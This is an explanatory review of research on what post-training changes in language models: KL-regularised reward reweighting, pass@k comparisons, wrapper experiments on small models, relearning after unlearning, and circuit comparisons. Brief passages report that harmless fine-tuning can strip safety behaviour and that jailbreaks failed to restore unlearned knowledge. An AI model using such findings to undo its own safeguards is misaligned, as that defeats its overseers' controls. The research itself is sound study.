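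All these lengths are upper bounds, since no procedure can compute the true minimum. A short program proves that the model needed little added information, but a long one doesn't prove that it needed a lot, because a shorter one may exist. In mathematics, the pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its best score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly what it takes to store all the model's weights at 16 bits each. The task may require a great deal of new information, or the search may have missed a shorter program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also could not measure $C(T_\delta)$, the complexity without a model, so they could not calculate how much information the models contain about each task.

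The critics' point still holds at high target scores. Even the largest programs did not raise Olmo3 32B's mathematics score much beyond 78.4%, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the remaining improvement may require much more information.

### Reward training as reweighting

Program length does not show how training redistributes probability among a model's answers. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, one can derive the ideal result exactly. For a single prompt, with $p_0(y)$ and $q(y)$ as the base model's and the trained model's probabilities for answer $y$, the objective is to maximise

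$$\sum_y q(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities $q(y)$ summing to one. Introducing a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $q$ and collecting everything that does not depend on $y$ into a constant $Z$ gives

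$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales so that the total is one. For two answers $a$ and $b$, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\;e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose one answer gets a reward of 1, every other answer gets 0, and the base model gives the good answer a probability of 0.001. With $\beta = 1$, its odds rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, and its probability reaches only 0.27%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the probability reaches 95.7%. The probability rises sharply as $\beta$ falls, passing 50% at a $\beta$ of about 0.145. The table shows how much the final probability also depends on the starting probability.

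| Base probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.27% | 95.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can therefore go from almost never giving an answer to almost always giving it, even though fine-tuning has only reweighted what it learned in pre-training. A large jump in a benchmark score does not by itself show that a model has learned something new.

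The formula describes a perfect optimum, but in practice the model learns only from the answers it samples. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of the groups of samples, and one with a probability of one in a million almost never appears. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, if the model samples no correct solution to a problem, training has nothing to reinforce. Developers of reasoning models often drop the KL penalty. The formula then places no limit on how far the model may move, but training on its own samples tends to keep it close to the base model.

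### Elicitation and creation

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses the reweighting formula to separate two effects of post-training. It distinguishes elicitation, which raises the probability of behaviour that the base model could already produce, from creation, which makes new behaviour possible.

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so if "could already produce" is taken literally, any change in the model's outputs counts as reweighting. Li and Liu therefore introduce a more practical notion, accessible support, which is the set of behaviours a model can produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. An answer that appears once in a thousand samples is in this set for most purposes. A long proof may be outside it if ordinary sampling nearly always goes wrong at some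 intermediate step, even though no single step is impossible. Reaching such a proof may take a search that retains promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that supply new information.

Li and Liu argue that the training method alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new, although people often describe supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions can teach a model things it would never have produced, and reinforcement learning that stays close to a reference model may only amplify what the model already does. To tell which has happened, one has to know where the training answers came from and whether the base model could have produced them.

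The definition is weak because it depends on a budget. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples, and a 64% chance in 1,024. The same training run could therefore count as creation under the smaller budget and elicitation under the larger one. Li and Liu accept this, and present accessible support as a diagnostic concept that has no single correct measure.

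### Does reinforcement learning extend reasoning?

The main dispute over whether fine-tuning elicits existing abilities or creates new ones concerns models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers. Researchers usually test these models by sampling repeatedly and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes rare correct answers common, the trained model should lead at pass@1, and the base model should catch up as $k$ grows.

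Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, on competition mathematics and tested it on held-out problems from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
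| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

More training made the model more reliable but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. With repeated sampling, another trained version of the model solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the base model solved the same 19 plus four more. In a sample of programming problems, the model could solve one new problem after reinforcement learning but could no longer solve four others. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model, although they checked this on only two problems.

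They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns by supervised training on a stronger model's solutions. A distilled model stayed clearly above its base model at every $k$ they tested. Supervised fine-tuning therefore extended what the model could do, while reinforcement learning did not. This is the reverse of the usual assumption, and it is the kind of case Li and Liu have in mind.

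On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 (96.4–97.4% against 96.2%). This is an exception to their summary that base models are ahead on every benchmark at large $k$. The base model was already near the maximum score, so the result is weak evidence about harder problems.

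Lucky guesses are a more serious difficulty. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess and found the same trend. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest remaining problems it had answered correctly. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The trend was similar in programming, where guessing is much harder because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

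### What the trained model contributes

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent repeated-sampling evidence. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from about 10% to 19%. The trained model was still well ahead at 64 attempts per problem, with 51.9% against 43.3%, but the two were level at 256, with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The researchers graded only final answers, and the base model gave a wider variety of them, so guessing may explain some of its catching up.

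Zhang and colleagues then built a hybrid that samples each token from the base model, but uses the trained model's top choice wherever it differs from the base model's. The top choices differed at only about 4% of positions, yet the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Forcing the base model to begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% by itself.

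Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model more than a few verbal habits. Inserting "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate the trained model's pauses for checking, cut accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary content words. The trained model seems to contribute by choosing the right word at the right point, and each choice affects everything that follows. The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

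Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model, that is, makes its likely answers even likelier. They used a sampling method that does this without training. It did not consistently improve results on AIME, but it also left more answers unfinished, so the sampling method itself may be partly responsible for the lack of improvement. The reweighting formula suggests that sharpening could fall short because it amplifies answers that were already likely, whether right or wrong, while reward training amplifies correct answers, including unlikely ones.

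At 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, more than either model alone, though only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. The trained model's choices may therefore be better than its own pass@256 indicates, because training also made its answers less varied. Zhang and colleagues do not claim this proves that reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning.

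Other researchers do make that claim. *ProRL* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite, holds that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the limits of a model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training needs some external structure to get a signal from problems that the base model never solves. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can improve a model on sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it build complex solutions that the base model did not have.

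For example, suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The chance of a complete solution is then about one in a million, so 256 attempts would almost never produce one. If training on shorter problems raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the chance of a complete solution becomes 12%. The base model could already do each step some of the time, so at the level of single steps, training only elicited existing abilities. But complete solutions were out of reach before training and are now easy to sample, so the change counts as creation by Li and Liu's definition. Repeated sampling of complete answers can detect that change, but it cannot show whether the model learned a new step or became more reliable at old ones.

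## Controlled experiments on small models whose capabilities are known

Repeated sampling shows only indirectly what a large base model could already do. Researchers can see this more directly in small models, because they can train the capabilities in first. Jain and colleagues did this in the study behind the wrapper hypothesis, the idea that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin transformation to capabilities that stay in place.

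### Relevance and wrappers

Jain and colleagues divide each input into an identifier, which specifies the task, and the data to perform it on. A capability $C$ computes a function $f_C$ of the data. Fine-tuning may turn this into $g \circ f_C$, meaning the model still computes $f_C$ and then applies a further step $g$ to the result.

A capability $C$ is strongly relevant to the new task if $g \circ f_C$ gives the right answer on every input the task could present, and weakly relevant if it does so only on the examples in the fine-tuning dataset. Suppose the task is to continue a film review in keeping with what came before. The ability to recognise sentiment is strongly relevant. The ability to spot negative words is weakly relevant, because such words usually indicate a bad review but don't in a sentence like "The movie was definitely not bad".

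When the capability was only weakly relevant, Jain and colleagues often found particular neurons or layers in the latter half of the model that seemed to carry out $g$. They call such a $g$ a wrapper. If the old performance comes back when they remove the wrapper, or train the model to forget it, they count the capability as revived.

### Counting a's and b's

Jain and colleagues compiled their first kind of model instead of training it. They used Tracr, a software library that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what the model computes and where. Their program counts the letter a in a string.

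The second kind of model, a transformer with about 3 million weights, learned from data. It was pre-trained on strings from a formal grammar with five kinds of task, such as counting a letter or locating its sixth occurrence. Tokens at the start of each string specified the task and the letter, so the researchers could control relevance by varying the share of pre-training questions about the letter b from 0.1% to 30%. At 0.1%, the model counted a's perfectly but got the number of b's right only 27.1% of the time.

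They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps to count b's, using strings with exactly one more b than a. For a string with 9 a's and 10 b's, a model can get the answer, 10, by counting the b's or by counting the a's as before and adding 1. The second method is a wrapper with $g(n) = n + 1$. It gives the right answer on every training example, but on a string with 4 a's and 10 b's it gives 5 instead of 10.

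The researchers varied how many of the fine-tuning strings fitted this shortcut to see when models used it. The table gives accuracy at counting b's after fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, for models whose earlier training rarely included questions about b.

| Fine-tuning strings that fit the shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.7% | 99.8% |
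| 50% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 85.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Pre-training a model to count b's gave only limited protection against the shortcut. One model, whose pre-training data often included the letter, counted it with 99.9% accuracy before fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on strings where the shortcut worked, it still scored 90.1% on strings where the shortcut failed. After 10,000 steps, it scored 19.6% on them. The model had apparently switched from a general method to the shortcut, although the general method was also correct on every training example.

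### Four tests for the old capability

The model in the last row of the table also appeared from its outputs to have lost its original skill. Its accuracy at counting a's fell from 100% to 17.5% on strings that did not fit the shortcut. Jain and colleagues used four tools to look for the skill, because each has known pitfalls when used alone.

The researchers began with pruning. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss on a task by about $-w \cdot \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w$, so removing the weights with the largest product of value and gradient should reduce the loss most. They used the loss on counting a's and deleted the neurons that ranked highest. In models fine-tuned at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored good performance on a's, and accuracy on b's fell correspondingly. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by over 60%,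 but only after fine-tuning on data with the shortcut. Although the selection uses correct answers to the old task, it seems unlikely that zeroing a few neurons could build a counter that wasn't already there.

Linear probes could also read the number of a's from the fine-tuned models, and accuracy rose through the layers much as it did in the base model. Accuracy dropped only when b had been rare in pre-training and the larger of the two learning rates was used. Probe success is less informative for the shortcut models, because a model that answers by adding 1 to the number of a's must still count a's, so the fine-tuning task itself preserves the capability. In a more informative test, the researchers tried to remove the skill by training the model to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. In most settings, a probe could still recover the correct count.

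The attention maps come from the compiled model, which originally attended only to a's. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, it still attended only to a's, and without the shortcut it had hardly learned the new task. After fine-tuning at $10^{-2}$ without the shortcut, it attended to b's and counted them with 98.8% accuracy, but it still attended to a's too.

The fourth test, reverse fine-tuning, trains the fine-tuned model on the old task again and measures how long it takes to recover. For comparison, Jain and colleagues pre-trained a model to count b's and then fine-tuned it to count a's. This baseline needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only with the larger learning rate. Models with a strongly relevant capability recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. The researchers defined wrappers for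 the weakly relevant case, so models with wrappers had only a modest advantage over the baseline, recovering in about a third fewer steps, though the advantage was greater at a smaller learning rate.

Another experiment tested for the original capability after fine-tuning without retraining the model. During pre-training, any of three tokens could prompt the model to count a's, and the researchers used only one of them in fine-tuning on b's. Afterwards, that token no longer produced the number of a's, but the other two still did so perfectly if b had been common enough in pre-training. The capability had clearly survived in those models, because their weights were the same whichever token was used.

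### Stories with twists

Counting letters is very different from writing text, so Jain and colleagues repeated the probing and reverse fine-tuning on models with 91 million weights. They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and labelled for features such as twists, dialogue and bad endings. The models learned to write stories with requested features. The researchers then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists.

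They tried three datasets for this. One simply left out all stories with twists. Another also relabelled foreshadowing as a twist, and a third attached requests for a twist to stories that had none. As a control, they pre-trained a model on data without any twists. They then trained every model on stories with twists and used a classifier to estimate how many of the generated stories had one. These are the results for the higher learning rate:

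| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists left out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Foreshadowing relabelled as twists | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Twist requests on stories without twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control: no twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The third dataset reduced twists to the control's level, where the remaining 12% may well be classifier error. The model trained on it then relearned faster than the control, which needed 3,000 steps to catch up. The percentages are noisy, and nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from only about 16 stories.

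The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes still detected twists in the fine-tuned models' activations almost as well as before, although recognising a twist in a finished story is a different skill from writing one.

### When fine-tuning did change the capability

The effect of the learning rate and the data on the outcome was clearest in the compiled models. The table gives their accuracy at counting b's on strings where the shortcut fails.

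| Learning rate | No shortcut in the data | 90% of strings fit it | All strings fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 39.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 27.2% | 0.7% | 2.2% |

When fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.1 on data without the shortcut, the model learned a new way to count b's, and its old attention pattern broke down. Reverse fine-tuning at 0.001 did not restore the old skill. When every string fitted the shortcut, the model still attended to a's even at the highest learning rate, because doing so remained useful. Fine-tuning thus replaced the capability when the learning rate was high and the old computation did not help on the new data.

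Results from a second compiled model suggest that no single learning rate is safe for every capability. The model's first block sorted the letters in a string, and its last block read off the fifth-largest. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find a letter of a different rank, which requires changing only the reading step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, only that step changed, and accuracy reached 91.1%. At 0.001, fine-tuning damaged the sorting step and accuracy was only 28.5%, although the same rate had left the counting model's attention to a's intact.

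Luo and colleagues offer an explanation for the role of the learning rate. They used Adam, a common training algorithm that keeps the size of each update close to the learning rate $\eta$ whatever the size of the gradient. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their signs fluctuate at random, it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to cover a distance $d$ is therefore

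$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

In their experiments with an artificial grammar, the time to suppress the deleted rules followed the first formula, and the time to lose the representations of those rules followed the second. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes suppression take 10 times as long and the loss of representations 100 times as long. At low learning rates, the representations therefore remain for much longer after the behaviour has gone.

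To check that random drift was the cause, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations still decayed on the same schedule. A penalty for moving away from the base model's weights could prevent the decay, while weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, could speed it up.

They saw a similar sequence in an eight-layer model pre-trained on English and French text and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that. On this account, a wrapper may be a stage of fine-tuning that ends if training continues long enough. Jain and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps in their counting experiments, so their results provide little evidence about what longer training would have done.

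### Shortcuts learned in pre-training

In the counting experiments, the models picked up the shortcut during fine-tuning. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) studies the opposite order, in which a model first learns to rely on a misleading cue and is then fine-tuned on clean data.

In one dataset, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each photograph, and the position of the box indicated the correct label. An image classifier trained on these photographs relied on the box, and its accuracy fell sharply when they moved the box at random. A classifier trained without boxes ignored them. Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if their predictions are unaffected by changes to the same attributes of the input. By this definition the two classifiers are dissimilar, even though both can classify their own training images.

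The next step is geometric. Given two sets of weights, one can evaluate the models on the straight line between them:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Two models are linearly connected if the loss along the straight path between their weights never rises above a straight line between the losses at the two ends. Lubana and colleagues found curved low-loss paths between the network that used the box and the one that didn't, but the two were not linearly connected, even after the neurons were reordered to match. Earlier work had found that fine-tuned models are often linearly connected to the model they started from. Lubana and colleagues therefore argue that fine-tuning on clean data may leave a model's reliance on a misleading cue in place.

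This argument depends more on the experiments than on the theory. Their analysis shows that a barrier on the straight line implies different mechanisms, but the claim about fine-tuning requires that the absence of a barrier implies the same mechanism, which does not follow. The box experiments support that claim, but only for synthetic cues in image classifiers. The researchers also designed a fine-tuning method that uses the missing connection to move a network to a different mechanism. In their tests, it reduced reliance on the cue more than several alternatives, including Kumar and colleagues' method of training the output layer before the rest of the network.

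*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports a related result for unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. In its theoretical model, one approximate unlearning method leaves the network dominated by a shortcut, even after further fine-tuning on the data it should retain. Another method, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted data, eventually learns the right features, but takes nearly as much optimisation as retraining from scratch.

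### What fast relearning proves

Reverse fine-tuning is the easiest of the four tests to apply to a large model, because it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Jain and colleagues reason that if a few steps of reverse fine-tuning bring a capability back, the original fine-tuning did not meaningfully alter it. But the capability may return quickly because the weights are close to a solution, whether or not any part of the model still computes the old result. Some closeness is inevitable, since 10,000 Adam steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ can move a weight by only about 0.01.

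How quickly training reaches a nearby solution also depends on the shape of the loss. For a loss with a single weight, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, and a learning rate of 0.01, each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1 - 0.01\lambda$. Covering 99% of the distance to the solution takes 459 steps with $\lambda = 1$ and 44 with $\lambda = 10$. Neither number depends on what the model has stored. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes the more general assumption that the loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, and proves an upper limit on the relearning delay that depends on the current loss and on how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. Real networks do not satisfy that assumption, but the result shows why a step count is hard to interpret on its own.

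The baselines in Jain and colleagues' experiments address part of this problem by showing that the old task is not so easy that any comparable model would learn it equally fast. However, the control models differ from the fine-tuned ones in two ways, because they never had the capability and their weights never passed through a solution that included it. A fine-tuned model might also have lost the skill as a whole but kept useful parts of it, such as the vocabulary and pacing of stories with twists, and it would still relearn the task faster than the control.

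*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) comes closer to separating the possible causes. Language models that had unlearned Korean or some types of arithmetic relearned them quickly. New, randomly initialised models trained to imitate the unlearned ones behaved the same way but relearned much more slowly. Relearning speed must therefore depend on something in the unlearned models' weights that does not show in their outputs. The experiment does not identify what, because the new models lack both any capability hidden in those weights and the weights' closeness to their values before unlearning.

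The test can also mislead in the other direction, because relearning can be slow even when the representations are intact. Luo and colleagues retrained their models on the full grammar at different points in fine-tuning. Relearning began to take longer while probes could still decode the deleted rules almost perfectly, because fine-tuning had kept lowering the rules' probability, which retraining had to reverse. Even with their representations intact, the simplest rules took longer to relearn than a randomly initialised network took to learn them. For the higher-level rules, relearning was much faster than learning from scratch until the representations decayed, as the wrapper hypothesis would predict. These relearning times come from a single random seed.

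Some recovery is possible without any stored capability. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers retrained from scratch without one of ten classes. A relearning procedure raised their accuracy on the missing class from 0% to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned material returned mainly when the new training text resembled it in structure, and that a shared topic mattered less. A quick return may therefore partly reflect how well the retraining data teach the form of the answer.

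Evidence that does not involve retraining avoids most of these difficulties. For the small models, the strongest evidence for the wrapper hypothesis is the pruning results and the alternative tokens that still produced the old answer. The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 that attribute lost performance to changes in how inputs activate an ability that is itself intact. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), by contrast, altered prompts, jailbreaks, examples in the prompt and lower numerical precision all failed to restore what a 6-billion-weight model had unlearned, but updating the weights restored it. The model may have kept the knowledge in a form that the first four methods could not reach, or it may have lost the knowledge while its weights stayed close to values that would restore it.

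It is risky to extend the conclusions of the small experiments to large models, because the researchers chose tasks for which they knew a relevant capability existed, and in the clearest cases they supplied a shortcut that made the old capability useful. Later work has some of the same bias. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) points out that studies of fine-tuning often use tasks that the base model already performs well. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a task amplified the mechanisms a model already used for it. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' results for strongly relevant capabilities, but it does not test what happens when the base model has little relevant capability.

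Large models also usually lack a control, which would be a second base model that differs only in never having learned the capability. Creating one would require another full pre-training run on filtered data, and without it there is no baseline for judging whether 100 steps of relearning is fast. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose. Models do sometimes lose safety behaviour after harmless fine-tuning, but this could be either because the unsafe capability was still running underneath the wrapper or because the model was only a short distance from it in weight space.

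## Layers and circuits compared before and after fine-tuning

Studies of large models lack the controls of the small experiments, but developers of many open models publish both the base model and its post-trained version. Researchers can run both models on the same inputs and compare them layer by layer, or find the circuit for a task in one model and test it in the other.

Early comparisons used BERT, one of the first widely used transformers. Kovaleva et al. (2019) and Merchant et al. (2020) found that fine-tuning changed BERT's attention patterns and activations, mostly in the layers nearest the output. Later studies have investigated how such changes affect particular kinds of information.

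### Facts, truth and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with two post-trained versions of each. One had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, and the other through every stage of post-training.

To find where a model retrieves a fact, they used pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model whether each was true. They then patched single activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured

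$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

A high value means that the answer depends on information carried by this activation. Repeating the test at every layer and position gives a map of the model. On seven sets of statements, the correlation between the maps of base Llama and its fully post-trained version ranged from 0.980 to 0.998.

These correlations may overstate the agreement. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero. Large effects appeared at only three positions (the subject, the object and the last token), so the maps share many zeros regardless of how fine-tuning changed the smaller effects. Individual entries still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

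The maps also show only where a model holds a fact, not how it encodes it. To test the encoding, the researchers patched activations between models. The post-trained model could almost always use the base model's encoding of a fact, but the base model often could not use the post-trained model's. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations and develops new ones, which the correlation between the maps could not have shown.

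They found less change in how the models represent truth. They computed a truth direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on false statements from its average on true ones. When used as a probe on the fully post-trained Llama's activations, the base model's direction classified statements about as well as the post-trained model's own, with differences of −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points across six datasets. Adding the base model's direction to those activations also flipped the post-trained model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding its own direction. By contrast, the direction that controls refusal differed between base and post-trained models.

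The statements were simple, and each prompt included four worked examples, so the base models could already do the task fairly well. Laubrock's negated statements were harder, and a change in the encoding did contribute to the improvement on them.

Post-training also changes how confident models are in their next token. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in entropy neurons, which sit in the last layer and favour no particular token but scale all the scores down, making the model less certain without changing its top choice. They picked the ten clearest examples in each model and found mostly the same neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. However, they compared only the neurons' weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still become more active if its inputs from earlier layers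 change. Entropy neurons may therefore still contribute to the change.

### Keeping track of boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, 2024) studied a case in which fine-tuning on arithmetic improved a very different skill. They gave LLaMA-7B, a base model, descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". The model had to complete the sentence with the right object. Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

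They looked for the circuit with path patching, which tests single connections between components. They replaced the signal along each connection they tested with the signal from a run on a prompt with random objects, labels and question. They scored the connection by the relative change in the probability of the correct object, $(p' - p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability before the replacement and $p'$ the probability after it. They kept the connections with the most negative scores. Working backwards from the output, they found 90 attention heads, then removed those that contributed almost nothing, which left 72. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and left the MLPs unchanged.

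They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, without adjusting the selection:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. In both arithmetic models, the base model's circuit scored higher than the entire base model had.

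The heads fall into four groups. The first appears to gather information about the structure of each clause. The second detects the position of the right object in the list, and the third passes that position to the end of the prompt. The fourth uses the position to find the object and copy its name to the output.

Prakash and colleagues patched activations between prompts to test whether the two middle groups of heads carry a position rather than the name of an object or box. They took activations from a prompt that asked about the third box and inserted them while the model read a prompt that had different objects and labels and asked about the first box. Heads that carry a position should make the model name the third object in the new prompt, and most of them did. The groups had the same functions in all the fine-tuned models.

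To find out which step had improved, the researchers ran Goat-7B and LLaMA-7B on the same prompt and copied the output of one group of heads at a time from Goat-7B into LLaMA-7B. Copying the heads that pass on the position raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy substantially. Copying the last group raised it to the level of Goat-7B, but this result is less informative because those heads output the object itself, so copying them more or less supplies the answer. Still, both results required the base model to use the fine-tuned model's activations, which it could not have done if fine-tuning had moved the information into unrelated directions.

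Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced the existing mechanism and did not replace it. Fine-tuning did enlarge the circuit, though. When they searched for it again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. The added heads did the same four jobs.

Zhang and colleagues' hybrid provides similar but less direct evidence for reasoning models. Once the trained model had supplied a few words, the base model could continue the reasoning with its own computation. But the two models exchanged only tokens, so the result doesn't show whether they represent a reasoning step in the same way.

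### Tasks the base model does badly

LLaMA-7B already tracked the boxes far better than chance, and none of the fine-tuning data was about boxes. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* examines the more common case, where developers train a model on a task because it does badly at it. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B, the paper's main model, solved 18.3% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 and correctly continued 15.7% of number sequences. Full fine-tuning raised these scores to 79.2% and 91.5%.

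The researchers estimated the importance of every connection at several checkpoints during fine-tuning and defined the circuit as the most important 5%. Between checkpoints, connections entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate that components did. The early layers changed little, and most of the rewiring was in the middle layers. They concluded that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting components that were already in use.

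The paper attributes the difference from Prakash and colleagues' result to the choice of task. Fine-tuning can strengthen a mechanism that already works, but a model that gets four fifths of its sums wrong may have no adequate mechanism to strengthen. Jain and colleagues' experiments with small models support this explanation, because their results also depended on whether the model had learned a relevant capability in pre-training.

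Prakash and colleagues tested whether the original circuit still worked in the fine-tuned model, while the mathematics study counted how many connections had entered or left the circuit. The same model could give both results, because the original 72 heads might still perform well even if most of the important connections in the enlarged circuit of 175 heads were new.

The gap between connections and components also comes partly from how they are counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. Suppose a component has ten connections and each drops out with probability 0.3, independently of the others. On average three connections drop out, but the component drops out only if all ten do, which has a probability of about six in a million. Even random changes to a circuit would therefore affect its connections more than its components.

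The model's circuit before fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. Even at that stage, the researchers found faithful circuits, meaning circuits that behave like the whole model. But a faithful circuit in a model that solves 18.3% of its problems mostly reproduces wrong answers. It may be a poor version of the mechanism found after fine-tuning, or it may do something else, such as produce a number of roughly the right size. The paper shows that these early circuits are more stable under changes to the data than those of a randomly initialised network, so they are not just noise, but their stability does not show what they compute.

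Using the rewiring to guide training gives better evidence that it matters. The researchers gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose connections changed most. The resulting model scored 82.7% on additions and subtractions up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random and 78.4% for ordinary LoRA with somewhat more trainable weights. The layers whose connections change most therefore seem to be good places to add trainable weights. However, identifying them requires the circuit of a model that has already been fine-tuned.

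### Facts a model can recite but not use

Fine-tuning can also add new information to a model without connecting it to the model's existing abilities. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most 6% of the questions about these facts.

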